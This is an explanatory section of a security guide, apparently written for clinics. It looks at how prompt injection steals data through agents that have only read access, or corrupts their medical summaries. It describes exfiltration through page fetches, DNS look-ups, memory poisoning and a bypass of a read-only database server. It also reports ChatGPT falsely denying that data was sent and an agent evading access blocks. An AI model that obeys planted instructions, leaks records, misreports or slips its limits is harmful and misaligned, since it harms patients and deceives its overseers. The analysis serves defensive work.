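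In some systems, the agent's answer goes straight to the attacker. Willison summarises a demonstration by the security company Cato against Atlassian, which makes support-ticket software. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee's AI tool processes it with the employee's access. If the tool's reply goes back into the ticket, the outsider can read it.

The clinic agent would have the same problem if it drafted replies to portal messages, or if the clinic sent the agent's summaries back to the referring practice. A patient could plant an instruction in a message and receive another patient's details in the reply. The data would leave through a channel the clinic uses every day, and the only safeguard might be the staff member who approves the draft.

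Memory can carry both data and instructions from one conversation into another. In Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration, a user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT once, and the file's instructions added two rules to ChatGPT's memory. The first was to read an email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected account, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and the connected account afterwards. The data then left through page fetches, as before.

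Radware's researchers also altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful medical advice even though no data left the system. If several people share one memory, that memory can itself leak data. A fact the agent saves while working on one patient's letter could appear in an answer to someone else.

Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in isolated environments that cannot connect to each other. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, however, all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and each could attach text to an item there that other accounts' environments could read. The researchers left a command there, and the victim's ChatGPT session retrieved it, collected data from the victim's Gmail account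 and left the results in the same place.

The attack began only when the victim pasted a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation or used a customised version of ChatGPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026). After that, it needed only one ordinary message, which ChatGPT answered as usual. The attacker needed a ChatGPT account but no server. By the time Check Point published its findings in September 2026, OpenAI had shut down the service that made the attack possible.

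*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) had already described a different way for data to leave the same code environment, through domain-name look-ups. Computers use these look-ups to find the numerical address behind a website's name. The environment blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed look-ups. A look-up reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, and the owner can read any text placed in front of the domain name.

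Check Point's researchers demonstrated the flaw with medical data. They built a customised ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor, and a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

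An attack on the clinic agent would probably begin with a document from a third party, although neither Check Point attack did. But once the model follows an instruction, the channel is available wherever the instruction came from. If the clinic lets its agent run code, for instance to plot laboratory results, it needs a list of everything that code can reach, including look-ups and package services that people rarely think of as internet access.

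### How much a narrow channel can carry

The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic put on web addresses made the channel narrower without closing it. Information theory measures the capacity of such a channel in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, and a choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits. With 36 fixed addresses, one for each letter and digit, each visit carries

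log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits

Over *n* visits, the agent can spell 36ⁿ different sequences. To pick out one of *M* possibilities, it therefore needs the smallest *n* for which 36ⁿ is at least *M*. The table applies this to the clinic agent.

| What the attacker wants to know | Possibilities | Bits | Fewest visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a named patient has HIV | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of the clinic's patients a fact applies to | 8,000 | 13.0 | 3 |
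| A date of birth within the last 100 years | about 36,500 | 15.2 | 3 |
| One diagnosis code | about 74,000 | 16.2 | 4 |
| A nine-digit Social Security number | 1 billion | 29.9 | 6 |

The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the US coding system. The number of codes changes from year to year, but four visits are enough to identify any of them and three are not, since three visits distinguish 46,656 possibilities and four distinguish about 1.68 million. To use only four visits, the model would have to convert each code into a compact four-character form. It would be simpler to spell out the code itself, which has three to seven characters, at one character per visit. The code for HIV disease, B20, would take three visits.

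For the yes-or-no question, the attacker would supply one address for "yes" and another for "no". With only one address, if no request arrived, the attacker could not tell whether the patient did not have HIV, nobody had opened the letter yet, or the model had ignored the instruction.

This method is slow for large amounts of text. A 2,000-character letter needs about 2,000 visits, whereas an agent that can write its own addresses could often send the whole letter in one. The average ChatEHR session involved roughly 800,000 tokens, or about 3.2 million characters at four characters per token. Sending that much text at one visit a second would take 37 days. Paul's attack on Claude was much smaller. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb estimates that it took about 30 fetches with 27 links to choose from each time, for a total capacity of about 143 bits.

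A narrow channel therefore makes whole records slow to steal but does very little to protect a single sensitive fact. It also protects a short list less well than the figures for whole records suggest. If 40 of the clinic's 8,000 patients had HIV, the agent could leak all their identities in 120 visits. The harder part would be finding these patients, which could take a single query if the search tool accepts a diagnosis, or thousands of record look-ups if it does not.

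A short string can also give access to much more data than it contains. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the image addresses carried download links rather than files. An agent that could send only one character per visit would need 100 visits to send a 100-character link, but the attacker could then download the file at full speed.

More visits also make detection more likely. Two thousand requests to an unfamiliar site should stand out if the clinic can see a log of them, but a single request looks like any other page view. Even an agent that can't choose the address can convey information through the timing, frequency or order of its requests. dyb traces this problem to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who described covert channels of this kind in 1973.

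### Demonstrations and known thefts of patient data

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, the Claude web-fetch attack, the Copilot Cowork attack and Check Point's two findings are all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft said it knew of no customer attacked with EchoLeak. The demonstrations prove that the channels worked in real products, but not that criminals have stolen patient data through them.

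Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, knew of no publicly documented, large-scale health data breach that anyone had attributed to an exploit specific to generative AI. Writing in November 2025, the two Google Cloud employees put this down to how new such systems were in clinical use. Three incidents reported since then involved both AI and health data, but planted instructions did not cause any of them:

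- An employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. It contained details of more than 3,100 patients, including the drugs they had received, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach*. The hospital began notifying them in October 2026.
- At Loma Linda University Health in California, somebody uploaded a file to an outside AI platform by mistake during a research study in May 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure* lists record numbers, dates of birth and limited orthopaedic information among the data it may have contained.
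- An OpenAI agent got into non-public files in the statistics system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, report that it went round access blocks while looking for answers during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

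Outside health care, people are already planting hostile instructions on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for such instructions by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Many of the instructions Google found were pranks or harmless guidance, but some tried to steal data such as access keys. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

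Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August. Searches of public websites cannot measure how often anyone plants malicious prompts in referral letters or portal messages.

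Few thefts are known, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. Johns Hopkins found its breach through an internal review, and it had an employee, a spreadsheet and a chat history to examine. If the clinic agent revealed one patient's diagnosis by opening a web page from the AI company's servers, the nurse would see a normal summary, and the clinic might have no reason to start a review.

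## Deciding how much a read-only tool set protects

Read-only access does not stop an agent from revealing a diagnosis by opening a web page, because doing so changes nothing in the clinic's records. It does prevent other harm, some of it worse. Whoever approves the clinic agent has to know which harms read-only access prevents and which it does not.

### The case for read-only access

The argument rests on three premises:

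1. An agent that cannot write to the records cannot tamper with them.
2. An agent with no email or messaging tool cannot send anything in the clinic's name.
3. An agent that cannot write anywhere loses many of the exits that carry the most data.

A read-only tool set protects most clearly against tampering. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes tests by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, including one on an agent that sorted support tickets and could write to the customer database. A hostile ticket made the agent encrypt every customer's email address with the attacker's passphrase, then give the ticket a priority as usual. At a clinic, the same attack could make every allergy list unreadable. The agent ran on GPT-4o, but TrendAI reproduced the attack with other agents, including Claude Code. Without write access, the attack would have failed even if the model had followed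 the ticket's instructions.

Write access also lets hostile text spread. Willison (2026) describes a flaw that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make the assistant copy them into the document it was drafting, and they could spread again when that document was used as a source. A read-only agent cannot spread instructions this way by itself, but a nurse could unknowingly spread them by pasting the agent's summary into a patient's record.

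Some developers keep the write and messaging tools and ask a person to approve each use. Willison reports that Anthropic tested this approach with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Removing these tools protects the clinic even when its staff are tired or in a hurry.

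The third premise holds where outsiders can read what the agent writes. For example, Willison (2025) wrote that making the connection to Supabase, a database hosting company, read-only stops an agent from passing stolen data to an attacker through a database entry. But he still saw "enormous risk" in the read-only connection.

### Theft needs data, hostile text and an exit

The three premises do not show that a read-only agent prevents data leaks. They would show this only if every leak required a write operation, but page fetches, image addresses and search queries can carry data out without writing anything.

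Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also devised the best-known test for this risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. His test amounts to a logical condition:

theft is possible only if D and U and X, where X = W or R

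Prompt injection can be used to steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Read-only access blocks only the methods of sending data that need write access. The clinic agent meets the first two conditions every working day, because its job is to read outside letters about patients. Whether a letter's author can steal data therefore depends entirely on whether the agent can send data out without write access.

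Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to demonstrated data thefts by blocking the route by which data left their own product. They cannot do that for a customer who combines tools from several companies.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers also treat risk as a property of the whole session. Whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can use. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that ran code. A clinic that reviews tools one at a time could approve each one correctly and still assemble an unsafe agent.

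The protocol has one hint for tools that change nothing and another for tools that reach outside systems, so a tool can carry both. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that 39.9% of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers carried both hints, the most common combination. One publisher's template accounts for most of these, and the share falls to 7.3% without it. The figures still show that tool developers treat being read-only and being closed to outside systems as different things.

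### Objections to the trifecta

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, noted that his own test covers only data theft, while a hijacked agent can do other damage. An agent that passes the test could still falsely tell a nurse that a patient has no allergies.

Another objection is that the test ignores how well models resist hostile text. If a model refused every planted instruction, the combination would be harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts had succeeded against three Claude models in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent was running in auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would like to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

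If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes means the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If those were a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It used a misleading file rather than planted instructions, so it was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. None of these tests involved a clinic's agent, and a clinic that relies on the model alone is assuming that it will also resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

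The test may also be too lenient, because data can leave without any hostile text in the session. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody trained into the model. They took user information from session memory and sent it out through ordinary retrieval or search tools. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that even without an attacker, a cooperative agent can exceed its task when its credential allows it, or carry a sensitive value from one tool to another. Removing the exit protects against all of these, whereas screening the letters would not.

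### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's test into a design rule and widens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

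If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Once the clinic agent opens a referral letter, it is processing untrusted input (A) and has access to private data (B), so the rule forbids it from also being able to change state or communicate externally (C). A read-only tool set stops the agent from changing records, but a live web tool would still let it communicate externally, which breaks the rule.

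Meta's example is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's private details. It may open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed, and a person confirms each booking. How well this restriction protects the customer depends on which sources are trusted, as Paul's attack on Claude's web tool showed.

An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another. It could look up a treatment guideline while it has no patient data, then permanently lose web access and open the record, so the guideline request could not carry anything from the record. This works only if the nurse knows which guideline the agent needs before it reads the letter. Any hostile text on the guideline page would still be in the agent's input when it opened the record.

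Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state as well as theft. It still has weaknesses that matter to a clinic:

- Two properties are enough for some harm. An agent with only A and B can give the nurse a false summary, and Meta lists misinformation in an answer among the outcomes that its rule does not cover.
- Meta does not define "state". A clinic should count the agent's memory as state, because Radware's ZombieAgent attack persisted in ChatGPT's memory.
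- The fallback is human approval. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Anthropic's result of 13.6% suggests that most would.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice, not as proof of safety. For the clinic agent, the rule is most useful as a reason to turn down a tool. Anyone who proposes adding web access has to explain whether the agent will give up A or B, or who will check each request.

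### How OpenAI ranks reading and writing

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's contact with the web and outside services. It also advises administrators on which actions in connected apps to allow for people who use the setting.

| Action | OpenAI's risk level |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing in an untrusted app | High |
| Writing in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High |
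| Writing in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium, but riskier than reading |
| Reading in a trusted app | Medium |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium |

OpenAI rates none of these actions as low risk. It considers reading in a trusted app a lower-risk way for data to get out, because reading leaves nothing behind for an attacker to find. But an attacker can still use this action to get data and then send it out by another route.

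The ranking depends more on who can see the action than on whether it changes anything. A query to an untrusted app ranks as riskier than a note that only colleagues can see, because the app's developer receives whatever the query contains. By this reasoning, the clinic agent would put data at less risk of theft by filing an internal note than by querying a drug database from an unknown developer. The ranking does not cover the risk that the note could be wrong and mislead a doctor.

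The levels are OpenAI's judgement rather than measured rates. OpenAI also says that Lockdown Mode cannot guarantee that data won't leak, and that a planted instruction could still cause an incorrect answer.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives another reason for caution about letting agents read sensitive records. Even if a person must approve any message the agent drafts, the agent has already read the records, and the data may leave through another permitted route. OpenAI adds that an organisation cannot always undo a disclosure. A clinic can usually restore an altered record from a backup, provided that somebody notices before a doctor acts on it, but it cannot take back a diagnosis that a stranger has seen. Read-only access therefore protects best against changes to records, which are often easier to repair than disclosures.

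### Why the label may be false

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a read-only tool only reads. In MCP, the tool's developer uses a hint to indicate whether the tool is read-only, and that hint may be missing, wrong or out of date.

Tools often lack behaviour hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* reports a census in which 26.0% of tools had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on them. Without that publisher, the share rises to 47.2%. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled a different group, servers that people install on their own machines, and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints.

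Under the protocol, if a tool has no hints about its behaviour, agent software should assume that it writes, may destroy data and reaches outside systems. Where the software follows this default, a missing hint causes extra confirmation requests rather than danger. But the protocol's maintainers say that software varies in how strictly it follows the default.

A false description is worse. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. Using a language model, the researchers found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools and on 35% of the servers. One tool was described as running database queries "safely", but its code ran any command and saved the changes. Another was described as converting a "local" PDF to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside company.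 A clinic could easily choose such a tool to read scanned referral letters.

Most of the mismatches were less serious. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a tool that could do less than its description promised. Undeclared side effects, such as hidden writes or uploads, were the main problem in 24.8% of the 1,907 mismatched tools, or about 2.5% of all the tools. At that rate, ten randomly chosen tools would have a 22% chance of including at least one with this problem (1 − 0.975^10). Real tool sets are not random, and mismatches cluster on a few servers, so the risk depends heavily on which developer's tools are used. Shi and colleagues found many mismatches that could arise without bad intent, when code changed after somebody wrote the description.

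A read-only label can also become inaccurate after a clinic approves the tool. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination. Developers in general are moving toward tools that can write. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that modify outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. This trend does not mean that any particular health connector will change, but a clinic should expect its suppliers to offer write actions eventually.

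### Hints, settings and credentials

A clinic can make its agent read-only in three places, which differ in who stops a forbidden write.

| Control | Who stops the write | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only hint on the tool | Nobody, unless the agent software acts on the hint | The developer makes a mistake, lies or changes the tool |
| Setting in the agent software | The agent software, before it passes on the request | Somebody has classed a write as a read, or the setting does not cover the tool |
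| Read-only credential | The server that holds the data | The account has more rights than the clinic intended |

OpenAI's help page for administrators, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, describes a setting of this kind. An administrator can allow only an app's read actions, or choose actions one by one and decide whether ChatGPT may use any that the app adds later. Some apps do not support this control, so the administrator can only decide who may use them. OpenAI also warns that apps may let users share PHI with third parties, a risk that a read-only setting does not remove.

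TrendAI's other database test shows why the credential matters most. The company set up a support agent that reached a Postgres database through a widely used MCP server whose software offered only read access. The database held customers' tickets, a table of comments that customers could see, and a table of login tokens that the agent's account could read. A hostile ticket contained instructions to copy the tokens into the comments. The agent did this in two tool calls, and the attacker could then read the tokens on the ticket's page.

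The server opened a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects changes, before it ran each query. But it passed on the agent's text whole, and the database accepts several commands in one message, so the text could end the read-only transaction and start an ordinary one. The database then carried out the write because the server's database account had permission to make it.

This was a demonstration, but the software was widely used. It came from a reference server that Anthropic retired in July 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) disclosed the flaw that August, when people were still downloading one version of the server 21,000 times a week. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public software library, until early 2026, when TrendAI reported it and Docker removed it.

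TrendAI had first asked an AI coding assistant to look for security flaws in the server. The assistant reported that the server was read-only. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it checked the code again and within seconds found the way to bypass the restriction. A clinic that asks a model to confirm that a tool is read-only could easily stop at the first answer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had similar trouble with its own Postgres server. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in the server and advised customers to connect through a dedicated database account with only the rights it needs. The database then enforces those limits whatever commands it receives. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2026) disclosed a flaw in the same server's default read-only mode. The flaw affected customers whose database account had administrator rights or could run programs on the database's machine, and AWS again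 recommended a restricted account.

If TrendAI's support agent had used a restricted account, the attack would have failed when the agent tried to write. The agent would still have read every token, because the account was allowed to see them. A credential also restricts the agent only on the server that checks it. The clinic's database can refuse every write, but it does not control a web page that the same agent opens next.

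### Four versions of the clinic agent

The table compares four possible tool sets for the clinic agent. Each of the last three adds one tool to the basic version, and with all four the database itself blocks writes.

| Tools | Read-only? | What can still leak | What misuse remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record tools on a closed network | Yes | Patient data in an answer that reaches the wrong person | Opening records the task does not need; a false or incomplete summary |
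| Record tools and live web pages | Yes | Anything from one fact to whole records, to the operator of a site the agent opens | The same, and hostile web pages can also cause it |
| Record tools and an outside drug-information search | Yes | Whatever the agent puts in its queries, to the search's operator and anyone who can read its logs | The same, and wrong or hostile search results can also cause it |
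| Record tools and email | No | Whole records, to any address the agent may write to | The same, and false messages to patients or colleagues in the clinic's name |

The version on a closed network has no way to send data out, so it passes both Willison's test and Meta's. For the network to count as closed, the language model has to run inside it, or the clinic needs a connection to the model's provider and a contract that lets the provider handle PHI. The screen where the nurse reads the answer also must not load images from outside.

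Letting the agent fetch web pages increases the risk far more than the unchanged "read-only" label suggests. The agent now has all three parts of the trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out), and a page fetch can leak a single fact as effectively as an email.

The drug search is harder to judge because its risk depends on who runs the service and what it accepts. If the search accepts free text, the agent could send a patient's name and history. If the clinic's software accepts only a name from a list of 2,000 drugs, one query carries at most about 11 bits of information (log₂ 2,000). The person who wrote the hostile letter normally doesn't see the query, but the service's operator still learns which drugs the clinic asks about, and a run of queries for one patient can suggest a diagnosis. Under OpenAI's ranking, this search would be medium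 risk with a trusted company and high risk with an unknown one.

Email is the only addition that makes the agent more than read-only, and the email version is the worst of the four if the agent can write to anyone. If the clinic's mail server delivers the agent's messages only to its own staff, and their mail program blocks outside images, an outsider would find it harder to get data from this version than from the one that opens web pages. The agent could still mislead staff by email. A clinic that sorted the four versions by whether they can write would reject the restricted email tool and accept the more dangerous web tool.

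### When read-only access does prevent exfiltration

Read-only access keeps data from outsiders if all of these conditions hold:

1. The server that holds the records enforces the permission.
2. Nothing the agent can use, including any code it runs, makes a request that an outsider can observe and that depends on what the agent has read.
3. The agent's answers reach only people entitled to the data, on a screen that loads nothing from outside.
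4. No memory or shared service carries data into a session that belongs to somebody else.
5. Every company that processes the text, including the model's provider, is entitled to have it.
6. The first five conditions remain true after each update.

A clinic that runs its own database can enforce read-only permission fairly easily, since an administrator can create a restricted account and check that attempts to write with it fail. Contracts with suppliers are routine in health care. The agent's memory is manageable if the clinic can turn it off or keep it separate for each patient.

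Keeping the agent from making outside requests is harder, because staff want features that depend on them. A doctor asks for current guidelines, a pharmacist wants drug interactions checked, and each feature sounds reasonable on its own. A supplier may also run its tools on its own servers, where the clinic cannot see what they contact.

Where the software allows it, an administrator can keep actions added by an update switched off until someone has reviewed them. This does not help if an update makes an existing read action contact a new service without changing the action's name.

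The condition on answers is the hardest to keep because it depends on what the clinic's staff do with the agent's summaries. Staff will copy them into letters, portal replies and messages to other practices. A summary corrupted by a hostile letter may then reach that letter's author, and no database permission would prevent that.

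## Checking for misuse that sends nothing out

A corrupted summary can harm a patient even if it goes no further than the nurse's screen. Suppose the clinic agent runs on a closed network with a read-only credential, and it summarises a referral letter for a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner. The letter contains a line in faint type instructing AI software to leave blood thinners out of any summary. The nurse gets a medication list without apixaban, and a doctor who relies on it prescribes a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. The records are unchanged and no outsider has seen any data, so checking the database's permissions and the network logs would not reveal a problem.

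Planted text could also make the agent invent a finding, favour a particular drug or provider, or open a second patient's record and mix its contents into the answer. If a nurse copies the answer into the chart, the next agent reads it as part of the record. Researchers have tested several of these harms, but mostly on models that answered questions without calling tools.

### Findings that disappear from the answer

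Early evidence came from medical images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) showed four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the lesion, either in the typed prompt or as text inside an image. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without the instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%, and the other two models also got worse. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content did not solve the problem, and telling the models to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

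Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, and some of the attacks were in the user's own prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this kind of harm is possible than of how often a current model would miss a tumour.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested a task much closer to the clinic agent's work. They asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model, to summarise the main diagnoses in each of 50 real discharge letters. In the middle of each letter they put a fake hospital style guide that called for one short, optimistic paragraph with no diagnoses, abnormal results or medications. The summaries were fluent but lacked clinical content.

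An AI judge that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50. Two physicians, told what kinds of attack to look for, read a sample of the answers under the same conditions and also flagged almost none of the altered summaries.

Neither the judge nor the physicians saw the original letters. A nurse who asked for a medication list would probably notice if the whole list were missing. A single missing drug is harder to spot because the rest of the list is correct, and the experiment did not test that case.

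Omissions are also common when nobody has attacked the system. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements. So a nurse who does notice that apixaban is missing will reasonably assume the agent made an ordinary mistake. The nurse may correct the list and never report the letter, leaving it in the record for the next reader.

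### Advice bent towards a drug

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) reports the best-known medical experiment. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a model for treatment. They tried to induce unsafe recommendations, from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without an attack, for a total of 216 dialogues.

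At the third of six turns, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. For the more dangerous drugs, this text included invented studies or guidelines. The models made the unsafe recommendation at the next turn in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 dialogues. In 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues, the recommendation persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

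A smaller test used only the thalidomide scenario, with five runs on each of three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. With so few runs, even a model that recommended the drug every time could have a true rate as low as about 48%, at 95% confidence.

These rates do not transfer to the clinic agent. The hidden text reached the models as part of the patient's own message, and in the smaller test a program in the patient's browser put it there. Someone who writes a referral letter has no access to that message. The models also had no records to consult and no tools. One finding does carry over. Training models to avoid dangerous medical advice did not reliably stop them from giving it once the planted text supplied a reason for it.

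Hauke and colleagues asked Gemma-3 to recommend a blood pressure treatment. They hid text in the record itself that instructed the model to prefer nifedipine and present the choice as neutral clinical judgement. Without the instruction, the model never recommended nifedipine. When the instruction was written as a style guide, the model recommended nifedipine in 35 of 50 answers, but 30 of the 50 answers revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note".

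In another version, the planted text imitated the markers that separate speakers' turns. The model recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases without mentioning any instruction, and the judge flagged none of the answers. Nifedipine is an ordinary blood pressure drug, so a doctor would have little reason to question the advice. A letter that steered patients towards one private clinic could be just as hard to notice.

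### How serious the harm is

Following a planted instruction does not always endanger anyone. A model might cite a fake guideline and still give sound advice. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built a benchmark that measures the harm in the answer. Of its 9,697 items, 644 have an attack in the user's question and 582 have one in a retrieved document. Most of the rest test ordinary or borderline medical questions. A language model scores each answer's potential harm from 0 to 4, and the benchmark reports

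rate(k) = (attacked cases scored k or higher) / (all attacked cases)

The researchers call rate(2) the attack success rate and rate(3) the clinical harm event rate. Both come from the same harm scale, so neither directly measures whether the model followed the injected instructions. The table gives results for four of the 13 models, tested without added defences.

| Model | Attack in question: moderate harm or worse | Attack in question: severe harm | Attack in document: moderate harm or worse | Attack in document: severe harm |
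|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

The results for documents matter more to a clinic. Three of the models had similar attack success rates on documents, but Llama 3.1 gave severely harmful answers almost five times as often as Qwen2.5. A clinic that compared only attack success rates would miss this difference. Medical training gave no general protection, since MedGemma and Meditron are both medical models.

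The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The document results are consistent with a test set of only 64 cases, which would make Qwen2.5's 7.8% five answers. The judge's output was unreadable in about 27% of attacked cases, and the researchers counted those as harmful. The two kinds of attack also used different medical questions, so the location of the planted text may not fully explain the gap between their results. All the models were open models from 2025 or earlier, and the documents they received always included the poisoned one.

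In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) reran the 582 document cases on a 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its answers were moderately harmful or worse in 28.9% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% for the three Qwen2.5 models in the original test. Newer models probably do better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the rerun used more cases and a different judge.

### False facts that newer models believe

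An attacker could mislead the model without giving it an instruction, for example through a letter that states a false dose limit or a nonexistent contraindication. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. One advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The nine models they tested often repeated such advice.

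Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested stronger models, but on exam-style questions rather than patient records. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added one false statement supporting a wrong answer. At the higher reasoning setting tested for each model, GPT-5.4 then changed to a wrong answer 36.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.0%. Clinicians reviewed 89 answers from strong models that had seen a false statement, and judged that 34 were wrong, relied on the false statement and could cause serious harm.

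Across all the models, false statements succeeded 69.5% of the time when they seemed to come from a guideline, discharge note or other official source, but only 18.5% of the time when they were attributed to the patient. A referral letter comes from another clinician, so a false statement in it may be more persuasive than the same statement in a portal message, even though portal messages are easier for an outsider to send.

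A full record offers some protection. When the models were given a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false statements supporting all the others, the average attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and the rate for the stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. But a referral letter often contains new information, and the rest of the record may have nothing that contradicts it.

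Web search also helped, cutting the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1% on one set of difficult questions. But live search would reopen an outbound channel for the clinic agent. A locally stored set of guidelines would avoid that, though Zhou and colleagues did not test one. A warning in the prompt that the added context might be false reduced the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

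A model's answer seldom shows what influenced it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added to medical questions an unsupported assertion that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 49% of the time, and in the part of the experiment that checked for disclosure, 87% of its answers never mentioned the assertion. Across the three models tested, an AI monitor that read only the answers caught at most 32% of the corrupted decisions when set to wrongly flag 5% of sound ones.

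None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Good scores on Gray Swan's benchmark are not a substitute, because it tests whether planted instructions cause harmful actions. A model could resist all of those instructions and still repeat a false dose from a letter.

### From one record to the next

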